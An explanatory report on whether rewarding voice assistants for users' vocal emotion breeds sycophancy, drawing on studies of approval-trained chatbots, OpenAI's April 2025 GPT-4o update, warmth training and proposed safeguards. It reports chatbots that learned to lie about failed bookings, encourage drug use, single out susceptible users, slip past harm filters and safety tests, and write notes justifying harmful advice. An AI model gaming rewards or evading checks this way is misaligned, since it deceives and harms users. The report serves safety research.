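A developer can easily mishandle the end of a conversation. When the woman hangs up, there is no new utterance to score, so a system that calculates mood rewards only when the user speaks will never subtract her final 0.7. Flattery then keeps its advantage, even though the developer used the right formula on every turn.

Subtracting a user's mood before the reply from her mood after it doesn't stop the reward from favouring flattery. It can correct for a user who was already tired, but all the candidate replies to her question start from the same mood, so the subtraction lowers every score by the same amount and the flattering reply still scores highest.

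### When users find out

Flattery may stop working once users see its results. If the reward covered months or years, as Cowen wanted, the woman's distress at losing her house could count against the original advice.

The later reaction has to be large enough to matter after discounting. Flattery starts 0.5 ahead of kind honesty. Suppose that when the woman finds out, she has one conversation at −1 when she would otherwise have sounded like 0.2, which costs the assistant 1.2. Let p be the chance that she finds out and the system attributes her reaction to the original advice, and let n be the number of conversations in between. With tone as the only reward, the long view corrects the incentive if

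p·γⁿ·1.2 > 0.5.

If discovery is certain and comes 20 conversations later, a discount factor of 0.99 per conversation reduces the loss from discovery to 0.98, and honesty earns more reward than flattery. A factor of 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.43, and flattery earns more. Flattery also earns more with a factor of 0.99 if the chance of discovery and correct attribution is 40%.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, provide evidence that feedback given after the outcome can change what a system learns. They trained shopping chatbots on the preferences of a simulated customer. One chatbot learned from judgements made straight after the conversation, and another from judgements made after the customer saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television she bought had the resolution she needed. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements learned to claim that products met requirements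 when they didn't.

The researchers then had 200 people use the two chatbots in an imaginary shop. At first, people rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their purchases met the requirements, the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 0.64 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.23 for the other.

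These were ratings rather than tones of voice, and the outcome was clear and came soon after the purchase. The woman with the ice-cream shop has to wait longer for her result, and she may blame a bad one on the weather, the bank or herself. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that judgements made during a conversation can mislead when consequences are delayed or the user needs to act on an answer before she can evaluate it. Judging the advice later helps most when someone can check the result and connect it to the advice.

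It also matters whether the assistant can influence the later judgement. Liang and colleagues took their outcomes from a simulation that did not depend on the chatbot's claims, so a chatbot could not improve the outcome by exaggerating. But an assistant could influence a user's later tone, because she may talk to it when the shop fails. If it told her "Nobody could have predicted such a wet summer", that might comfort her, and the assistant might still be rewarded for the original flattery.

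Users may also learn to discount praise from an assistant that praises everything, which would reduce Δv but not necessarily stop the flattery. *Emotional Agency* (Kőszegi, 2006) models an adviser who wants her client to be happy, has information he lacks and can't reveal it directly. She shifts her decisions toward those that suggest good news. For instance, a doctor might choose a milder treatment because a stronger one would frighten the patient. But the client's hopes depend on how things are likely to turn out, so these distorted decisions leave him worse off and less hopeful on average. Training that compares one reply with another, while users' expectations stay the same, can lead an assistant to make the same mistake. To detect the loss, a developer would have to compare whole assistants for long enough that users learned how far to trust each one.

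Some users never discover that something is wrong. Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, observes that scrolling through social media can soothe a lonely person without meeting her need for company. An assistant that comforted her every evening could score well for years while she saw less of her friends. A longer record of her voice would not correct the reward, because no single evening's recording would show what she was missing.

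Other users discover the problem and leave. If the woman deletes the assistant after losing her house, it never records her anger. If the developer adds up each customer's rewards over time, the total would at least be missing the good scores she might have given later. But if the developer averages the scores of recorded conversations, her leaving would not count against the assistant, and the average might even rise after the unhappiest customers had gone.

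## What happens to language models trained on user approval or for warmth?

Text models trained on simulated users' approval have learned to lie to those users and encourage their drug use, and models trained only to write more warmly have become less accurate. Both results support the worry about rewarding a model when its user sounds pleased or calm, but neither experiment used speech. The few tests of sycophancy in speech models evaluate existing models rather than training them on how users sound.

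Researchers suspected that training on approval leads to flattery before these experiments. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, as did preference models, which are reward models trained on such choices. It remained unclear how much of assistants' sycophancy came from this kind of training and how much from pretraining.

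Optimising replies for Starling, a publicly available reward model, barely raised sycophancy, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement on only a minority of questions. All of this research concerns written answers. It applies to voice only if hearing the answers that people prefer to read also makes them sound pleased.

### Simulated users who give a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn approval from users played by another language model. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety. In each round, the chatbot held many short conversations, and the simulated users gave a thumbs-up to the best and a thumbs-down to the worst. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings and used the updated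 version in the next round.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only individual replies labelled good or bad, whereas many methods need two replies to the same message. A developer could therefore use it with tone of voice, labelling a reply good when the user sounds pleased and bad when she sounds annoyed.

The researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or hurt someone. These users approved of supportive replies, and the chatbot learned to encourage them and even advise them on how to do it. In the second, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

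In the third, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to disapprove when the chatbot admitted the error. It learned to claim the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or to keep asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

This is probably the result that carries over best to voice, because it doesn't depend on users being gullible. Almost anyone who is falsely told that her flight is booked will sound satisfied, so even a detector that reads her satisfaction perfectly will reward the lie. She will be angry when she finds out at the airport, but a reward based on her next sentence won't reflect that.

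In the fourth scenario, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as try smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could improve their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

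#### When only a few users are susceptible

Most people who confide in a therapy chatbot probably don't want it to praise their drug use, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. One group approved of harmful encouragement, and the chatbot saw background information suggesting that these users were gullible or too dependent on it. The other users were independent and approved of sound advice.

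When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising the rest properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible group shrank. It also persisted when the background information no longer described these users as gullible, so the chatbot could learn from other cues which users to target.

A user-emotion reward could create the same incentive, but these chatbots had a written description of each user. A speech model would have to infer whom to target from the user's voice or words.

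#### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the data.

They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and reject harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best.

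In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. It asked questions like "Are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?", which are harder for the filter to reject than a false confirmation. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

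A filter for a speech assistant would have the same difficulty and would also have to assess how the assistant sounds. If it were given only transcripts, it could approve a correct warning that the assistant had delivered too casually for the user to take seriously.

#### Tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and the chatbots often scored no worse than before training. The therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on the tests might have thought the problem was solved.

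The tests failed partly because they lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Another model, given the chatbots' answers to prompts like those used in training, could detect open encouragement of drug use but often missed subtle steering. Testing a speech assistant with only calm voices could miss targeting in the same way.

Reading the model's reasoning didn't solve this either. When the researchers let a trained therapy chatbot write private notes before answering, the notes almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They had not trained the chatbot on such notes. It would therefore be risky to treat an assistant's claim to be protecting a user's well-being as evidence that it was.

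#### What simulated approval can establish

The researchers decided what would please their simulated users, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it. The 2% condition makes this limitation less serious, because it requires only a few users to reward harmful replies.

Williams and colleagues point to some related evidence from people. Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human judgements could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. Those people were evaluating text for someone else. Williams and colleagues think such evaluators are harder to exploit than ordinary users, because a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator and can't adapt to their weaknesses.

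They also trained over conversations of up to ten steps, which some theorists expect to produce worse manipulation. Harm did not increase significantly, but the training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence that longer conversations are safe.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem in a product with real users, who were mostly typing. It finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

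OpenAI had made several changes at once, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as another reward. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

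The Williams experiment trained its chatbot mainly for simulated users' approval, whereas OpenAI's update combined users' approval with rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. So an approval signal may do harm even as one part of a larger reward. A voice developer's reward would probably be more like OpenAI's in this respect.

The evidence about the cause is weaker, however. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial on its own. It also suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report comparing the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

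OpenAI missed the problem in testing because none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It also had researchers studying emotional reliance and how a model mirrors its user, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

A tone reward could cause more trouble than the thumbs ratings did, because it would produce a score on nearly every turn and could easily dominate the total reward. It could also cause less trouble, if its scores were so noisy that training learned little from them. OpenAI's experience doesn't show which is more likely.

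### Models trained to sound warm

A model can become more sycophantic without any reward for pleasing people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five text models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate warm replies. To create the training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the facts.

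The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medicine, at 8.6 points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across models and tasks. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are above these averages.

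The errors could sound very considerate. In their earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) asked a warm version of Llama, for example, whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat. It said it was so glad the user had asked, then told her that many such foods can contain hidden meat and that she should check the labels.

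#### When the user is sad

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. Without a remark, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly.

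The warm models were also more likely to endorse a false belief. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and the gap rose to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. In one exchange, a user says she has been feeling down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects her, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

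The tenant with the lease could be at similar risk, but only if her assistant responds to a sad or worried voice the way these models responded to written sadness. The experiment tested only emotion stated in words, so it doesn't show whether a sad tone with neutral words would have the same effect.

#### Was warmth the cause?

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before this training. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions.

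The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

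These checks make it likely that the warm style was responsible, but the style included more than a friendly tone. According to the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add reassurance and encouragement and to validate the user's feelings. A model trained on many examples that validate feelings may start validating beliefs too, even if every fact in those examples is correct.

How far this applies to speech therefore depends on whether training can change the assistant's words. A reward like the one in *EchoChat*, which covers wording, is closer to the warmth experiment than a reward that affects only delivery.

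A user-emotion reward could lead to the same loss of accuracy indirectly. The chatbots that Jaques and colleagues trained on users' reactions became more supportive and cheerful. If a speech assistant also learns that warm wording makes people sound happier, it might start making the same kinds of errors as the warm models, even if no user ever sounded pleased by a false answer.

### Sycophancy in speech models

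Speech models give in to their users, sometimes much more readily than text models. *Hearing is Believing?* tests models on 4,319 questions about sounds, reasoning, arithmetic and ethics. After a model answered, the user expressed doubt or suggested another answer. In one variant, the user's original request assumed a wrong answer. The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

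The researchers compared speech with text on the arithmetic and ethics questions, using three models or families of models. When the question and the user's pressure were both in writing, the models abandoned 14% of their correct answers on average. With either one spoken, the average rose to between 18% and 19%, and with both spoken, it rose to 42%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 4% to 21%, and Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio from 35% to 80%.

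Speech made the models easier to mislead, but it did not make them better at accepting valid corrections. They corrected 31% of their wrong answers when everything was in writing and 23% when everything was spoken. The researchers suggest that a spoken challenge may influence the models more strongly, and that the models may retain a spoken question less firmly. If they do retain it less firmly, poor memory accounts for some of what looks like flattery.

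The researchers also varied how fast the user spoke. Models gave in slightly more to fast speech and slightly less to slow speech, although there were many exceptions. People often speak faster when they are anxious, so an anxious user might receive a little more agreement than a relaxed one. But the researchers changed only the speed of a synthetic voice, not its emotion, and left other aspects of prosody, such as assertiveness, to future work.

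Training can also make speech models less sycophantic. *Hearing is Believing?* reports that training three open models on 5,000 examples, most of them about resisting misleading pressure, made them less likely to abandon correct answers. A speech model's sycophancy therefore depends largely on what developers reward.

#### Changing only the emotion in the voice

Other researchers have kept the user's words the same and changed only how she says them, but they measured safety, not honesty. In *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife, either neutrally or angrily. An assistant that hears the anger should try to calm the situation before answering.

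Gemini 3 Flash did best of the eight audio models tested, acknowledging the anger and either warning the user or declining in 20% of cases. Four models never did so. When the researchers described the anger in writing, the best of three text models did so in 88.8% of cases. Human listeners had recognised the emotion in 91% of the clips they checked, so unclear acting doesn't explain much of the difference. The researchers had also reminded the audio models that a speaker's delivery might matter.

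Speech models' failure to act on emotion in a user's voice offers some protection against the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed. A model that ignores fear in a caller's voice can't single out frightened callers for false reassurance, unless their words also reveal their fear. But the models in *VoxSafeBench* were not trained on users' emotional reactions for the test. Rewarding a speech model for making distressed people sound better would create an incentive to use these vocal cues.

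Some voice systems also pass the user's emotion to the language model as text. When EVI used an outside model, it wrote emotion scores next to the transcript. These scores resemble the written descriptions that text models acted on in *VoxSafeBench* and, to a lesser extent, the statements of sadness in the warmth experiment. Both sets of results may therefore apply more directly to a system built like EVI than to one that processes the sound itself, although a sadness score of 0.7 differs from a user saying that she feels down.

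The emotion in a user's voice can also make a speech model's replies less safe. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) tested models on malicious requests with the same words and speaker but different emotions. Some emotions drew far more unsafe replies than others, and moderate emotion was often riskier than strong emotion. The study doesn't show that a worried voice makes a model more likely to say something false and comforting.

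*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that sycophancy made people feel more aligned with an AI, especially when the AI was arguing for a position. This suggests why users might reward sycophancy.

No published study appears to have trained a speech assistant on its users' vocal emotion and then measured its honesty. To test this directly, researchers would train two copies of the same speech model, one with a user-emotion reward and one without, and ask both questions with unwelcome answers. They would need to record each question in both a calm and a distressed voice, using identical words, and report the results for distressed users separately.

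## Do people rate a soothing assistant higher when it has helped them less?

People have rated written advice higher when it took their side, even though it left them less willing to apologise after a quarrel. The evidence on voice assistants is less direct. In one experiment, a sympathetic voice assistant got higher ratings than a merely polite one for the same poor service, and its users' anger rose less. A four-week trial of voice chatbots was more reassuring, at least for people who used them briefly.

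### Sympathy from a bank's voice assistant

Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Feelings*, asked 394 people to play bank customers and talk to a voice assistant about a missing $500 transfer. The assistant ran on Hume AI's EVI, and one of the four researchers worked at the company.

The researchers wrote prompts for two versions of the assistant. The empathic version responded to emotion in the caller's voice with supportive, validating words and a suitable tone. The other was polite and professional but didn't acknowledge the caller's feelings. In some calls, the assistant repeatedly misunderstood the caller, at points the researchers had chosen, before it solved the problem.

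When nothing went wrong, the two versions did about equally well. When the assistant kept misunderstanding, callers' average satisfaction was 4.34 with the empathic version and 3.36 with the other, and they rated their own verbal aggression at an average of 3.79 and 4.22, respectively. The paper doesn't give the length of these scales or how much individual answers varied, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. It also omits the average satisfaction for calls without failures, so readers can't tell how much of the lost satisfaction sympathy restored.

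Efthymiou and colleagues explain the effect in two steps. Callers thought the empathic version had more of a mind, which made them feel more strongly that someone was there with them, and that feeling was associated with higher satisfaction and less aggression. The estimated effect through these two steps was 0.21 for satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.34) and −0.15 for aggression (−0.26 to −0.07). Empathy had no significant effect beyond this. But the researchers varied only the assistant's behaviour, so the order of the steps is an assumption. Satisfied callers may have been more inclined to believe that the assistant had a mind.

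Callers also used more positive language with the empathic version. Their transcripts, scored using a list of positive and negative words, averaged 0.20 with that version and −0.16 with the other. During the failures, EVI's anger scores rose by 0.00077 per message with the non-empathic version and showed no significant trend with the empathic one. The two slopes differ by about two and a half standard errors, so the difference is probably real, but it is small. If the scores ran from 0 to 1, anger rose by only about 0.015 over 20 messages.

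Those scores came from Hume's own detector, which uses wording as well as tone. Callers who answered a kind assistant with more polite words might therefore have scored as less angry without sounding calmer. Listeners could have checked this by listening to the recordings without knowing which version the caller had used.

Even so, this is rare evidence that an assistant's manner can affect the emotion a detector finds in real people's speech. A reward for less anger would have favoured the empathic version, even though the researchers made both versions fail and then solve the problem.

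The sympathy looks like ordinary courtesy. A bank clerk who keeps mishearing a customer should apologise, and the customer is no worse off for it. Any harm is more likely to affect later callers. If the bank's managers see a satisfaction score of 4.34 instead of 3.36, they have less reason to fix an assistant that keeps mishearing people. If they also train the assistant on that score, it can earn some of the reward for a smooth call by apologising well after a bad one.

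All the callers eventually got help with their imaginary $500, so the experiment doesn't show whether sympathy would have kept them satisfied if the assistant had never solved the problem.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments with written advice have varied both what the assistant tells people and how it says it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two of them. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third, for a total of 2,405 participants in the United States.

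In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is at fault. Reddit users had blamed the person who posted the story, but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had supposedly done. In the other experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of typed chat. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

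The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after support than after criticism, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to make amends | Quality of the reply | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from an AI or a person (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
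| Typed chat about a real conflict (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

These ratings came from real people, whereas Williams and colleagues simulated approval. Some participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had been criticised, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been supported.

Participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they considered the supportive and critical chatbots equally objective. One reason may be that models seldom say outright that the user is right. When a user asked about having misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model replied that this seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship apart from money.

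The supportive chatbot may not have given worse help in every case. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had agreed that the person was in the wrong. In the chats about real conflicts, nobody judged who was at fault, and the researchers had asked participants for ambiguous situations. Some participants may have behaved well, and a chatbot that called their actions unacceptable would have misled them. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so participants may have preferred the supportive one partly because they disliked being condemned.

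The experiment that varied the wording comes closer to testing whether kindness can make honest criticism welcome. Participants read a reply written either in the style of a close friend or in a more machine-like style. The friendly style didn't significantly change how they rated the reply's quality or whether they would use the chatbot again. According to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that a more neutral delivery "made no difference". But she was talking about written style, and a friendly style is not the same as tact. The participants only read the replies, and nobody recorded how the participants sounded.

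Another experiment suggests that the result depends on what researchers ask. Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots, according to Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026). People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more than the one that challenged them and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed answers. A chatbot without special instructions had much the same effects as the agreeable one. A developer who asked users what they had learned might therefore choose the challenging chatbot. A pleased voice is probably better evidence of enjoyment than of learning.

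#### Evidence that people don't always prefer flattery

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with a different result. In it, 1,500 people received advice from a language model on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The model was sycophantic, in that it flattered people and gave disproportionately many reasons for doing what they already wanted to do. On average, the advice still moved them away from their first inclination, which most of the experts surveyed had not predicted. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect, and participants did not prefer the more sycophantic advice.

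The two sets of results can both be right because they use different comparisons. Schwardmann compares people's choices after the advice with their first inclinations. Cheng and colleagues compare a supportive chatbot with a critical one, so their results don't show what people would have thought without any advice. A somewhat flattering adviser could leave people more balanced than they were before, but less balanced than a blunt adviser would.

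The preferences are harder to reconcile. They may differ because Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own conduct in a quarrel, where criticism is more personal than in many economic decisions. If so, a reward for pleasing users would do more damage in conversations about relationships than in those about, say, savings accounts.

Researchers also disagree about how much agreement is normal. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who questioned human baselines such as highly rated online comments. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers' reply, argues that the right baseline depends on the role people expect the AI to play, such as adviser, editor or assistant. The choice of baseline matters less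 for the experiments on people, which compared two kinds of reply directly, although those using imagined disputes also relied on Reddit's verdicts.

### Four weeks with a talking chatbot

These experiments all measured people's reactions after a single conversation or reply. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The engaging voice was more emotionally responsive in both intonation and words. The researchers also assigned people to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

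On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so both changes might have come from something else, such as the season.

Comparing people who spent equal amounts of time with the chatbot, the researchers found slightly better results for voice than for text:

| Difference from text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
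|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 |

These differences are statistically significant but tiny. They also exclude any effect voice had by making people talk longer. Average use was 4.35 minutes a day for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice.

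People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The advantages of voice also faded with heavier use. Among people using the neutral voice, longer use was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than among people using text. But participants chose how long to talk, so these results don't show that heavy use caused the harm. Someone who was becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more often.

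The trial doesn't show that warm voices are harmful in general. People who began with high emotional dependence ended less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. Among voice users, heavy use had worse results with the neutral voice, which was less supportive, than with the engaging one. An automatic classifier found empathetic responses in 47% of text messages, 43% of the engaging voice's messages and 29% of the neutral voice's, so the comparison between voice and text did not compare a more soothing assistant with a less soothing one.

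The classifier also flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% for text. The researchers suggest that voice systems may cut people off before they finish a thought.

People who felt that the chatbot recognised and cared about their troubles socialised slightly more with other people. Those who felt that it shared their emotions were more dependent on it, as were those who trusted it more. These too are only correlations. The bank's callers were more satisfied partly because the assistant seemed to have a mind. The same kind of impression might make one annoying call easier to bear and also encourage dependence over a month.

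Participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so we can learn little from the trial about people who talk to a companion chatbot all evening. The researchers also didn't measure whether the chatbot's advice was accurate or train it on participants' voices. A soothing voice may do little harm to most people's social lives over a month and still falsely reassure them about a lease.

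### Whether an assistant should soothe people at all

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues that expressions of empathy from AI could make people better off, whether or not the AI has any feelings. Such expressions can leave people feeling heard and cared for. ChatGPT seemed to respond to everyone with the same patience, whereas human listeners get tired and often favour people from their own group. People may also tell a machine things they would hide from a person, because they worry less about being judged.

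The paper relies partly on its authors' typed conversations with ChatGPT. It also cites a study in which health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions higher than doctors' answers. The researchers acknowledge that these raters were not the people receiving the empathy. The bank experiment is more relevant here because the callers themselves rated the sympathy they received.

Curry and Cercas Curry (2022), in *Computer says "No"*, reject this use of conversational AI altogether. They argue that emotions carry information and lead people to act. Grief can show a person and her family how much she valued what she has lost. If a boss refuses to promote the best candidate because of her gender, a colleague's anger may lead him to write a complaint, and an assistant that calms him down may prevent it.

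Curry and Cercas Curry say that deciding whether to soothe an emotion requires judging whether it fits the situation and rests on good reasons. Pleasant emotions can be mistaken too, as when someone is proud of a nephew's maths results without knowing that he cheated. A good friend also considers the person's character, and might encourage the anger of someone who rarely stands up for himself but discourage the pride of someone who is often arrogant. They argue that a conversational system can't make these judgements because it doesn't understand emotions, and that it can't be held responsible when it gets them wrong. They write that people should stop feeling bad because there is nothing left to be upset about, rather than because someone has invented "an emotional pacifier".

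The bank callers had good reason to be angry, because the assistant kept misunderstanding them. The empathic version limited their anger before it had solved the problem, which is the risk at issue here. A defender could reply that it also acknowledged their feelings, so the callers no longer needed to get angrier to be heard. That reply would be stronger if the assistant had then started to understand them.

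The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a system can't determine which emotions are appropriate. A language model given the information that a man has chest pain and an aching left arm may well be able to identify his fear as justified. It is less likely to have information about whether a caller habitually lets others take advantage of her. The fact that a machine can't be held responsible doesn't settle the question either, since the company that deploys it could be.

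Avoiding emotional responses also has risks. The trial's neutral voice was closer to what Curry and Cercas Curry recommend, but the classifier flagged it more often than the engaging voice for failing to offer support or notice distress. If a user says her father has died, the assistant probably shouldn't give her only a list of funeral directors.

Inzlicht and colleagues concede that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behaviour, such as exploiting people close to the user, and that empathy requires moral discernment. They also insist that users should know when empathy comes from an AI. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this knowledge isn't enough to protect people's judgement. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but flattery changed their views of the dispute about as much as when they believed a person had written it.

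The two papers disagree about whether an assistant with good judgement should soothe people, but both give reasons against training one only on how calm its users sound, since that reward doesn't depend on whether the users' fears are justified.

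## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what does the law require?

A developer can keep users' emotions out of the reward, limit their weight in it, or test whether the trained assistant gives upset users worse answers. Each approach prevents only some failures, and the law does less. Companies in the European Union must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, but outside workplaces and schools the EU's AI Act doesn't specifically ban training an assistant with the results.

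The studies described so far tried some of these safeguards, or parts of them:

| Safeguard | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|
| Use emotion as an input but never as a reward | Tried in *Sympatheia* and in Shi and Yu's first experiment |
| Penalise frustration only after a verified error | Only a proposal, though *NARLE* filtered out emotion unrelated to the task |
| Maximise mood only among replies that pass an accuracy check | Partly tried: Williams and colleagues filtered text conversations for harm, not accuracy |
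| Replace the immediate reaction with later reports or outcomes | Tried by Liang and colleagues, who trained on simulated customers |
| Train delivery and content on separate signals | Tried in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* |
| Ask the same question in different moods | Tried with written emotion for accuracy, and with spoken emotion for safety |

### Keeping emotion out of the reward

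The simplest rule lets the assistant use the tenant's anxiety to choose a gentle tone, but her "Oh. Okay." never affects its reward. The developer can enforce this by deleting the emotion scores before anyone assembles the training data, so the assistant has no direct incentive to make her sound relieved.

Users' emotions may still influence training indirectly. If the developer trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, an assistant that detects fear can learn that frightened users approve of reassurance. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned something similar from written descriptions of their users. Words such as "Thank goodness!" also stay in the transcript, so a reward model trained on users' next messages can learn to predict relief without an emotion detector. A company also selects for an emotional effect if it releases whichever version makes users sound calmest.

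Even a developer who avoids all this should test the assistant on unhappy users. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained made more mistakes when users wrote that they were sad, although their training did not reward them for cheering users up.

### Penalising frustration only after a verified error

A less strict rule lets tone affect the reward when a record shows that the assistant made a mistake. If a user asks for an alarm at 6:15 and the clock's log shows that the alarm was set for 6:50, her annoyance lowers the reward, but a tenant's annoyance does not lower it when the assistant correctly tells her that her letting agent has no time on Friday.

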